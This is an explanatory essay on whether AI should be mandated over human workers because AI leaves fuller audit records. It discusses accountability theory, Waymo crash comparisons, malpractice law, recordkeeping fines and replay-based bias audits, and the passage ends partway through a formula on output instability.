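# Whether AI should be required in place of people because it is easier to audit

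## The argument and the terms it depends on

Auditability means leaving enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to reconstruct and judge conduct. An AI system can store all its inputs, actions and outputs, while most human work leaves behind only its results and perhaps a few notes. Some people conclude that AI is more accountable than human workers, which can lead to the view that the law, an insurer or a cautious employer should require AI in place of people for certain tasks.

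A hypothetical benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year. In June, a man writes to ask why the office refused his claim in March. If a caseworker made the decision, she has handled a few hundred files since and barely remembers his, and her note on it reads "income over limit". If an AI system made the decision, the office has a complete record of the documents the system received, the software version, each intermediate step, the result, and the time to the second. Anyone with access can rerun the case with one fact changed and see whether the result changes.

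*Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, considers nearly the same case, in which a process for awarding a benefit is suspected of bias against some group. A human decision-maker can lie about her motives, or sincerely believe she was fair despite an unconscious bias. With an algorithm, a checker can confirm that group membership was not an input, rerun the case with only that field changed, or collect statistics on how the group fares. The post concludes that anyone who wants to understand a decision is "better off working with an algorithm than with a human decision", but it does not propose requiring anyone to use one.

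### Records and who controls them

A log is a record of what a system or person did, made automatically at the time. The caseworker's note is a record but not a log, because she wrote it herself and chose what went in. The office's computers do keep a thin log of her activity, which shows that she opened the file at 10:14 and closed it at 10:22. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between passive record-keeping, which captures events automatically, and active record-keeping, which needs a person to write down what the machine cannot pick up, such as the reason for an action. The EU AI Act also uses the word this way. Its *Article 12* requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to allow for the "automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime.

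Retrospective review means examining records after an event to find out what happened and whether it was acceptable. The man asks for this in his letter, and it differs from approving a decision beforehand or watching it live. Auditability makes such a review possible but doesn't guarantee that one takes place. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) breaks auditability into five technical conditions and distinguishes it from auditing, the work of reconstructing behaviour from evidence. The paper also distinguishes it from observability, the engineers' term for being able to watch a system run. A monitoring dashboard may list every tool the system used but omit who approved what.

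*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says the decisions and actions of AI agents should remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". Who is authorised depends on custody, or control over a record, which covers who stores it, who may see it and who decides on its release. Suppose the company that sold the office its AI system keeps the files on its own servers, under a contract that lets it turn down claimants' requests. All the evidence about the March refusal would exist, but the man could not get it. The AI Act leaves some room for this, because the European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

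Custody also affects whether anyone should believe a record. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. Evidence integrity is the assurance that nobody has altered or deleted a record since it was made. It is separate from access, since a vendor could refuse to show anyone a log that is provably untouched, and a caseworker could hand over her notes on request after rewriting them the night before.

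### Explaining a decision

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a decision in a form people understand. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021), the US standards agency, described it as whether people can easily understand a model's operations. The draft used "transparency" for whether the output is enough to evaluate compliance, which is close to auditability. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats explainability as a condition of fair procedure, meaning that people affected by a decision must be able to learn the primary reasons for it.

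A decision can be explainable without being auditable. The caseworker might telephone the man on the day of the refusal, tell him that his savings were above the limit and what the limit is, and explain that he can reapply when they fall below it. He would understand the decision. But if she kept no copy of the bank statement and wrote nothing down, no outsider could establish what the statement showed or whether savings were the real reason. The same problem would arise if an AI system wrote a clear refusal letter and the office saved only the letter. A decision can also be auditable but not explainable. An auditor with a full log may be able to confirm exactly which documents went into a large neural network, and to repeat the run, even though nobody can put the network's reasons into words the man could follow.

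### Answering to someone

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complains that it has become a dustbin for good intentions and offers a narrow definition. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

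The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior, or even a journalist. For the benefits office, an appeals tribunal might ask whether the refusal was lawful, an ombudsman might ask whether the office treated the man decently, and a parliament might question the minister about the whole scheme. These bodies ask for different information and apply different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

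Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who think sanctions must be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without being able to punish anyone, and because forums sometimes reward good conduct. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, since an agency can publish everything it has without any particular body scrutinising it. Some forms of control, such as orders and budgets, do not meet it either, because they steer conduct in advance, whereas accountability looks back. Officials who expect to answer for a decision do, however, tend to take more care over it.

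So a system can be auditable without being accountable. If the office's AI system keeps complete, tamper-evident logs and the office opens them to any researcher who asks, a competent outsider could reconstruct the March refusal in an afternoon. But if there is no appeals tribunal, the ombudsman has no jurisdiction, and the director doesn't have to answer letters, no one outside the office has the authority to rule on the refusal. John Millington, a reader commenting under Princeton CITP's post, argued that whoever applies an algorithm to him is accountable to him only as far as he has some power over them.

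Technical writing often gives accountability a weaker meaning. Nian and colleagues define it as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. This definition requires neither a forum with powers nor consequences, so the office just described could meet it while failing Bovens's. The two definitions agree that without evidence there is little to judge. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), supporters of Bovens's framework regard transparency and explainability as necessary but not sufficient for accountability. The man with the refusal letter needs accountability in Bovens's sense, because he wants someone who can overturn the decision if it was wrong.

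A person harmed by a system has no fixed place in the two-party scheme of actors and forums. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) includes that person by adding a third party, the public, to the actors who build or operate a system and the forums that regulate them. Courts often arbitrate when the parties contest a harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* would instead make the harmed person part of the forum, arguing that suffering harm through blameworthy action is almost always enough to give someone the right to demand explanations.

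In Bovens's account, the actor is an individual or an organisation. When an AI system refuses a claim, the party that must answer is therefore the office, the vendor, or an official in one of them, and the log is evidence about the conduct they answer for. Working out which of them must answer is a difficulty that predates computers, known as the problem of many hands. A decision passes through so many people that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with this. It can hold the organisation liable as a body, make the person at the top answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each official by his or her own contribution. He thinks the last is morally the most adequate, and it also depends most on the records.

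### From harm to remedy

Between a wrong decision and its correction lie four steps, which together make up the accountability chain:

1. A record captures the harm.
2. Somebody finds it there.
3. Somebody attributes it to a person or organisation that can answer for it.
4. Somebody with the power to do so acts on it.

Political scientists describe much the same sequence. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who describes accountability as starting with establishing facts and assigning responsibility, followed by judging conduct and then sanctioning it. The chain splits "establishing facts" into two steps because a fact can be recorded without anyone reading the record.

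The steps multiply. Say that 500 of the office's 10,000 decisions in a year wrongly harm a claimant. Write *r* for the share of those harms that the record captures, *f* for the share of captured harms that a reviewer finds, *a* for the share of found harms that the reviewer can attribute, and *c* for the share of attributed harms on which someone acts. The number of claimants who get a remedy is then

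500 × *r* × *f* × *a* × *c*.

If *r* is 0.4, *f* is 0.1, *a* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5 with caseworkers, these made-up figures yield 8 remedies. If a logged AI system replaces the caseworkers and makes equally many mistakes, and *r* rises to 1 while the other shares stay the same, the office remedies 20. If nobody reads the files, *f* is zero and the office remedies none, whether people or software made the decisions. In practice, replacing people with software would probably change the other three shares too, and they might move in either direction.

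### Five premises and a conclusion

Spelled out, the case for requiring AI because it is easier to audit runs as follows.

1. AI systems leave a fuller record of their conduct than people do, and outsiders can test them more fully.
2. That record captures the harms that matter.
3. Someone independent reads the record, and consequences follow.
4. Reviewers judge people and machines by the same standard.
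5. The gain is large enough to justify compelling the use of AI, and not merely allowing it or recording people.

Therefore, AI should be mandatory for the task.

Premises 1 to 3 cover the steps from record to remedy. Premise 4 concerns the comparison between caseworkers and software. If a tribunal tolerated a 5 percent error rate in one but not the other, the number of faults it upheld against each would be a poor guide to which serves claimants better. Premise 5 differs in kind because it moves from the claim that one way of working is better to a rule that forbids the alternative. Somebody could accept premises 1 to 4 and still think offices should be free to choose whether to use AI. It is also possible to accept only premise 1 and conclude that the office should hire more auditors.

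An AI mandate is any rule or pressure that compels the use of AI for a task. Parliament could impose one by passing a law that only an approved AI system may decide benefit claims. One could also arise without legislation if courts began to treat human decisions as negligent wherever an AI system that keeps logs was available, if insurers refused to cover offices that still used caseworkers, or if a ministry gave contracts only to bidders who automate.

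A recording mandate, by contrast, requires an organisation to record people's work while they go on doing it. The benefits office could record calls, capture the caseworker's screen and refuse to let her close a file until she has entered a reason. Such a rule is meant to produce some of the same evidence and leaves her in her job, though it may change the job. Chappidi and colleagues take up Philip Agre's idea of "capture", from the 1990s, which holds that someone has to break an activity into units a computer can represent before computers can track it, and that the people doing the work then begin to adjust to the tracking. For example, a caseworker who must pick from a menu of twelve reasons will tend to decide cases for reasons that are on the menu.

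The EU's logging duty applies where an organisation has already chosen to use a high-risk AI system, so it is neither kind of mandate. It doesn't require anyone to use AI, and it doesn't cover a caseworker's own decisions. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. From 2 December 2027, an EU benefits office that used such a system to process claims would need one capable of logging, but Article 12 would not apply if caseworkers handled the claims instead.

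## Where recorded AI is compared with unrecorded people

Auditability is rarely the main reason given in the best-known arguments for replacing people with AI. Advocates point to fewer injuries, better diagnoses or lower costs, and use the records as proof. If an argument would still hold with the human workers recorded as thoroughly as the machine, it rests on performance. If it would fail, it rests on the records, and a requirement to record the workers would meet the same need without replacing them.

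### Waymo's crash figures

Driving is the case with the most data. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes a running comparison with human drivers there. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The comparison does not account for who was at fault in crashes.

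| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars had about 3, while human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58. The advantage also varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

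Waymo's researchers had to build the benchmark behind those expected numbers, because nobody was logging human drivers on the same streets. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) start with police crash reports and states' estimates of the miles people drive, and match them to the places, road types and vehicle types in which Waymo operates. This excludes freeways. They also give more weight to the districts where the taxis spend most of their time, because dense areas have more crashes.

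The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the human total includes both cars' miles, so both cars have to count as crashed. Waymo's total includes only its own car's miles when that car hits somebody else's. The national rate is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so an analyst who used the crash rate would make people look over 40 percent safer than they are.

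The last step accounts for crashes that are not reported to the police. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that these make up 32 percent of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The other two rows of the table have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

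### Two kinds of crash record

Waymo counts its crashes and miles using sensors, while the figures for human drivers are largely estimates. The company publishes its mileage by location, and its cars detect contacts too slight for most people to mention. It can also estimate from sensor data how much a collision changed a vehicle's speed. In 41 percent of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the change was under one mile per hour. Waymo doesn't offer a human equivalent because nobody can estimate one with much certainty. A human driver's crash enters the data only if someone reports it, and the human mileage figures are annual averages, so they can't show how much driving took place late at night, when crash rates are higher.

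Still, the comparison uses only a small part of what the cars record. It needs a complete count of crashes and miles, but little of the video or the software's moment-by-moment reasoning. To classify an injury as serious, Waymo requests the police report and relies on what the officer wrote.

A complete count of automated vehicles' crashes is also hard to compare with the count for human drivers, because companies and private motorists report under different rules. From 2021, NHTSA required companies running automated vehicles to report even trivial contacts, such as a robotaxi scraping its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about injuries or about damage above some threshold, typically $1,000, and many don't do even that, in some cases because they fear higher premiums. The police never hear about roughly half of all crashes,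 according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) dealt with the mismatch by reviewing the reports one at a time. The three researchers started with 1,692 records that robotaxi companies had filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, "absent expensive automation sensors and prominent names printed on the sides of vehicles". Two of the three had to agree. They judged that 22 percent would have led to a police report.

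Waymo cars with no driver were in 64 of the crashes that passed this test, over about 50 million miles. Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4 percent higher, based on a small sample.

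Teoh and colleagues judged 17 to 19 percent of the incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars to be worth a police report, which implies around 350 incidents in all, or seven per million miles. Comparing that raw count with the police figures for human drivers would suggest that Waymo's cars crash roughly 70 percent more often, whereas counting only the incidents judged worth a police report shows that they crash 68 percent less often. The better-recorded party looks worse until somebody adjusts for the difference in recording. Here the adjustment depended on the judgement of three people reading incident narratives, a method Teoh and colleagues themselves call unsustainable as fleets grow.

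In June 2025, NHTSA brought the crash-reporting thresholds for companies closer to those for police. Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the new rules dropped some reports and did little about companies that under-report. That worry has some basis, since California regulators concluded that Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, had not been fully truthful about a 2023 crash. The rules also don't require companies to disclose their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but nobody can calculate crash rates for the other companies without theirs.

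### The public-health argument

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who works in a trauma centre, argued in a *New York Times* op-ed in December 2025 that Waymo's crash data create a "public health imperative" to expand the use of driverless cars quickly. He compared the data to results from a medical trial that is ended early because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. More than 39,000 Americans died in crashes in the year before he wrote. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he said that pursuing the technology properly could eliminate crashes as a leading cause of death in the United States.

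He also argues that machines are easier to correct. Waymo's cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses, and Slotkin answered that a software update can fix such a fault quickly, whereas impatient human drivers pass school buses hundreds of thousands of times a year. This argument depends on records more than the rest of his case does, because engineers need to know what the car did before they can correct it. But according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox*, the cars kept passing school buses after the update.

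The comparison with a medical trial can also be used to argue against driverless cars. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, sets Slotkin's op-ed beside a passage in which a co-author of a forthcoming book on automated driving finds it odd that testing continues when a drug trial with so many deaths would have stopped. That objection is weak as it stands, because people die in both arms of many drug trials and what matters is whether more of them die on the drug. Slotkin's version also has a gap, because a trial assigns patients to treatment at random, and large trials usually have an independent board that sees the data as they come in. Waymo chose where its cars would drive, and it holds the detailed records itself.

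Slotkin's argument for robotaxis rests on safety, and the records serve to measure it. If every human driver's car had the same sensors as a Waymo, the benchmark would be much better, but his argument would still depend on the safety data. It would grow stronger if people turned out to crash more often than the police data suggest. If robotaxis injured as many people as human drivers do, perfect logs would give him no reason to want more of them.

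Kelsey Piper draws a more limited conclusion from similar data in The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*. She calculates that an 80 percent cut in American road deaths would save more than 31,000 lives a year, and she wants cities to allow driverless taxis. She also cites a team at the newsletter Understanding AI, which reads every serious crash report and blamed Waymo for only one or two of the 30 to 40 crashes in each six-month period. But Piper opposes making the cars compulsory for everyone and says good drivers should keep the freedom to drive. She makes an exception for dangerous drivers. Courts now hesitate to take licences from repeat drunk drivers, and officials hesitate to take them from unsafe elderly drivers, because losing the car can mean losing a job or the ability to buy groceries. She argues that courts and officials could be stricter if driverless taxis were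 available. The software would then be close to mandatory for people who lose their licence this way and still need to travel by car.

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do. Their reason, like Slotkin's, is the risk of injury, not auditability.

### Zipper's objections

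David Zipper, a transport writer and senior fellow at MIT, disputes both the numbers and the policy. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reports the doubts of several independent researchers. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told him that Waymo controls what it releases and that outsiders lack the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes crash and location datasets. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses Liu's concern, since nobody at Waymo did the sorting. But it still relied on Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' own accounts of their crashes.

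The researchers also raise several doubts about whether the comparison is like for like. Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Excluding freeways from the human figures helps, but doesn't fully solve this. Electrek notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on the slowest streets, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. In California, the taxis also drive around half their miles empty between passengers, with no occupants to be hurt. That could explain some of the gap in injuries, but not why collisions between cars and pedestrians are less frequent.

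Remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, and Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, says a safety claim is incomplete without an account of that help. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, points out that each major software update creates a somewhat different driver, and suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" when they release one. An analyst could separate the miles before an update from the miles after if the log recorded the software version, as the benefits office's does, but would then have far fewer miles for judging the version now on the road.

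There have been too few deaths to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. When Zipper wrote, the cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, calculated that this was a worse rate than the American average of roughly one death per 80 million miles, but two crashes are too few to establish a reliable rate. Even over 271 million miles, average drivers would be involved in only three or four deaths, so a single bad crash would change the result. Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo's head of safety research agreed that the company couldn't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

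Zipper's argument about policy doesn't depend on any of this. He argues that if driverless cars are pleasant and cheap, people will take more trips in them. If cars become 20 percent safer per mile but total driving in a city grows by 30 percent, crashes rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The 20 percent is his hypothetical figure, though. With the 68 percent reduction in the IIHS study, driving would have to more than triple before crashes rose. His argument is stronger where riders switch from trains and buses, which are already much safer than cars.

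He also lists cheaper ways to save lives, such as narrower lanes, devices that keep drivers to the speed limit, and automatic traffic cameras. Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Because the cameras also record human drivers, these measures could make streets safer and provide better evidence without driverless cars.

### Machine diagnosis and malpractice law

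Law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and computer scientist Joelle Pineau made the best-known argument that the law could end up requiring AI in medicine. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), they predict that this could happen without new legislation. Under malpractice law, doctors must give the care that a competent doctor would have given. Once machine-learning systems diagnose a condition demonstrably better than people, a doctor who misdiagnoses it without one will have trouble showing that she met that standard. Hospitals and insurers will see the risk and insist that doctors use these systems.

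At first, a doctor and a machine may get the best results by working together, because they make different mistakes. As the machine improves, the doctor's corrections will more often be wrong, and the hospital will have less reason to pay for them or accept liability for them. The hospital, at first under pressure to use the machine, will then be under pressure to leave the diagnosis to it.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau warn that decisions may become hard to audit when machines make most diagnoses. The databases that developers use to train later systems fill up with machine-made diagnoses, and fewer doctors produce independent judgements to check them against. Froomkin and colleagues recommend changing liability law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

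So their argument for requiring AI rests on accuracy, and auditability counts against it. A hospital could log every scan, software version and output, which would let an investigator reconstruct what the system did on a given day. But the log wouldn't show whether the diagnosis was right. Checking that takes a later biopsy, the patient's eventual outcome, or a doctor with enough practice to disagree. Replacing a doctor with software also adds less new evidence than replacing a driver who leaves no record, because doctors already keep notes, images and test results on each patient.

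### Text messages on Wall Street

Financial regulators have fined firms for failing to keep records of their employees' work. American securities rules require brokerage firms to preserve their business messages. In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million for not keeping messages about business that employees had sent by text, WhatsApp and personal email. Those employees included supervisors who were supposed to enforce the firm's messaging policy. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission added a $75 million fine. In September 2022 the two agencies fined a group of Wall Street firms about $1.8 billion for the same kind of failure.

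The firms broke the rule by failing to keep the messages, so the regulators didn't have to show that any of the missing ones had been used to cheat a client. The agencies' whole argument was about auditability, because investigators could not read messages that no longer existed or had never reached the firm's archive.

It also fails the opening test, because the objection to the trader disappears if the bank archives the trader's phone. Firms can install archiving apps, ban business talk on personal devices and discipline people who ignore the ban. The rule requires recording and carries very large penalties, yet people still send unrecorded messages.

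Even so, a rule of this kind can favour software without mentioning it. A bank that needs routine client questions answered can hire a person, who might text clients from a private phone, or install a system whose every message is archived. The more the bank expects to pay for an unrecorded text, the more attractive the system becomes. But employees can also paste client business into an AI chatbot on their own phones, so bringing in AI can open a new unrecorded channel.

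### Mandates without a statute

A law directly requiring the use of AI would probably struggle to pass, at least for American roads. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* notes that the United States has no national law requiring people to wear seat belts, and regulators have struggled to require even automatic emergency braking. When the article appeared, the country had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis and 285 million registered vehicles. Politicians in Washington state and Massachusetts have instead considered banning driverless vehicles unless a human driver is aboard. Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), urged the Senate to require documented safety cases and a national repository of crashes and miles, which would make every company's cars easier to judge without requiring anyone to ride in them.

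Pressure to use AI can arise indirectly, without a vote, through the standard of care, which is the level of caution a court expects of a careful person in the same position. Courts can raise this standard above common practice. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though many owners did not yet supply radios. A lawyer for the man whose benefit claim was refused in March might likewise argue that a careful office would have used the AI system.

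But negligence law usually requires the missing precaution to have caused the harm. A radio would have kept the barges out of the storm. A more accurate system might have kept the office from refusing a valid claim, but a log would only have shown afterwards how the refusal happened. A negligence argument for requiring AI therefore depends mostly on its accuracy and very little on how easy it is to audit.

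Insurance pricing is a second route, but better records can raise the price. In the benefits office's earlier figures, caseworkers and the AI system each wrongly harm 500 claimants a year, but the logs raise the number who get a remedy from 8 to 20. If each remedy costs the office's insurer €5,000, the annual bill rises from €40,000 to €100,000. An insurer looking only at payouts would charge more for the AI system until it made 60 percent fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. Logs can save an insurer money in other ways, by making investigations cheaper or exposing false claims. In driving, the discount would come mostly from fewer crashes. Peña cites an analysis with the reinsurer Swiss Re of Waymo's first 25 million driverless miles, which estimated that property-damage claims were 88 percent lower than for human-driven vehicles and bodily-injury claims 92 percent lower.

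Compliance duties work like the messaging rule. When the regulator demands a record, managers replace the people who are expensive to record. These duties can also have the opposite effect. The EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't cover caseworkers' decisions, so a benefits office that wants less paperwork has a reason to keep its caseworkers.

Auditability has the most influence in procurement, because a buyer can explicitly require it. A ministry putting its claims work out to tender might require a time-stamped, machine-readable record of every step in every decision, and the ability to rerun any case on demand. A contractor with caseworkers could supply the record by capturing screens and calls, at some cost, but it couldn't rerun a caseworker's reasoning. The rerun requirement would therefore exclude every bidder that relied on people, even if the ministry never mentioned AI.

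## Why an algorithm can be tested in ways a person cannot

A contractor that uses caseworkers could not rerun a case on demand, because nobody can return a caseworker to the state she was in when she first decided it, change one fact and have her decide again. This is the best support for premise 1's claim that outsiders can test AI systems more fully than they can test people.

Edward Felten, the computer scientist who wrote Princeton CITP's post, blames secrecy for making decisions less accountable. He was answering social scientists who thought it obvious that algorithms do this. A company that keeps its algorithm or data secret has chosen to do so, and a committee that announced its decisions without reasons would be just as opaque. But an algorithm, he writes, "cannot hide from everyone the details of how it reached its decision", because someone with access can always examine them.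 Nobody, including the caseworker, has that kind of access to a caseworker's mind.

Such an inspection can miss favouritism, as one commenter's story shows. The commenter's aunt, a biology professor, once handed over her class's test and homework scores and asked what weight to give each so that certain students would get certain grades. Anyone could have checked the resulting formula and found that she applied it to the whole class alike, even though she had picked the weights to favour particular students.

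### Records of how an algorithm was built

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, extend the argument to choices like the professor's. They discuss American discrimination law and decisions such as hiring, where an employer picks a few people from a pool. People often confuse the two algorithms involved. The "trainer" uses data on past workers to produce the "screener", which takes an applicant's details and returns a score.

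A human manager has some equivalent of both, but a court can't examine either, and it often can't tell from statistics why the manager rejected a woman. For example, if a firm has filled a job 10 times in five years and 20 qualifications might matter, a rejected woman will rarely match a hired man on all of them.

The developers of a screening algorithm must decide which outcome to predict, which facts about applicants to supply, and how to train the algorithm, including which past cases to use. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that any discrimination in the algorithm comes from one of these decisions. Suppose a data-entry firm measures output by hours at work instead of data entered. Women who do more of the childcare at home may then score lower. A rejected applicant's lawyers can find that choice in the firm's files, ask for the reason, and compare the answer with what the firm's performance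 reviews have rewarded for years. An expert can also repeat the training on invented records in which Black workers are more productive, and check whether the resulting algorithm still favours white applicants.

These tests depend on the firm having kept the data, the objective and a record of its training choices. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to keep all three, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their argument doesn't yet cover systems such as web search and online advertising, which companies retrain so often that they may not keep a usable snapshot of any one version.

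Only part of the argument applies to language models. A vendor trains the model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then adjusts it using people's ratings and other feedback. Nobody at the benefits office chose an outcome for it to predict about claimants, and the office couldn't hand over the training data if a court asked. Anyone who can run the model can still experiment with it.

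### The replay test

Nobody can tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, so an investigator has to run it. A replay test runs a stored case through the same system again with one fact changed, to see whether the decision changes. Suppose the man whose claim the office refused in March suspects that his nationality counted against him. An auditor would:

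1. Retrieve everything the system received in March, including its instructions and anything it looked up.
2. Load the version of the model that decided the claim, with the same settings.
3. Run the claim unchanged and confirm that the system refuses it again.
4. Change the man's nationality wherever it appears, leave everything else alone, and run the claim again.
5. Compare the two decisions.

If the auditor skips the unchanged run, a different decision at the end proves little, since the system might have changed its answer anyway.

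A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software around it usually picks each token at random, using probabilities the model has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Above zero, the random draws depend on a starting number called a seed, and an auditor who has the seed can often reproduce them.

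An auditor has to hold more fixed to rerun an AI agent, which takes several steps and uses other software. The list in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) includes retrieved documents, available tools, and the response of every database or web page the agent consulted. If the office's system checked the man's income in a live register in March, the rerun has to use the March answer. The altered claim may also lead the agent to consult an immigration database that it didn't consult the first time. The log has no response to that query, so the auditor would also need a snapshot of the database.

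### Counting reversals

Suppose the office's system is an ordinary program that always gives the same answer to the same claim. Half the claimants are citizens and half are foreign nationals. The auditor reruns all 10,000 of the year's claims with the nationality switched, and 300 decisions reverse. The nationality field made the difference in exactly those 300 claims, and the auditor has the file number of each one.

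For caseworkers, the auditor has to compare the approval rates of real claimants. Say they approve 50 percent of citizens' claims and 47 percent of comparable claims from foreign nationals. The number of files needed in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are 0.50 and 0.47. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 keeps the chance of detecting a gap when none exists at 5 percent, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.4991 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,350 files per group.

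The auditor needs 8,700 comparable files, most of a year's claims, to establish that a gap exists, and even then can't tell which claimants it hurt. A caseworker who decides 1,000 claims a year would need almost nine years to decide that many. From one year of her decisions, split evenly between the groups, the auditor could reliably detect a gap only if it were about nine points or more.

Researchers can run experiments on people too. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces name-swapping tests of language models to a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés with racially suggestive names and found substantially different callback rates. An ombudsman could similarly send the benefits office invented claims designed to be comparable. But a caseworker who saw both versions of a claim might notice, so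 each version would usually have to go to a different caseworker, and the ombudsman would still need thousands of claims. The experiment also would not explain why the office refused this particular man in March.

Auditors who replay decisions also need to record whether each reversal shows that the person's attributes hurt or helped them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that 8.0 percent of decisions on a standard set of American census records changed when protected attributes were changed, but only 0.90 percent were cases where the person had been denied a favourable decision because of those attributes. At the benefits office, those rates would mean 800 reversals and 90 people harmed. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the figures were 2.7 and 2.65 percent, so nearly every reversal showed harm.

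### When the same claim gets different answers

An exact count is impossible if the system gives different answers to the same input. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues measured how often this happens with a medical AI agent in *Instability Floors* (2026). They gave it 16 invented patient cases ten times each, with nothing changed, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. On average, two runs of the same case gave different answers on a decision 8.7 percent of the time. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. The disagreement was concentrated in borderline decisions. With the main model, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same all ten times.

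At 8.7 percent, about 870 of the office's 10,000 decisions would change on a rerun that altered nothing, and a real bias might barely add to that number. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision, the expected share of reversals is

instability floor + *d*².

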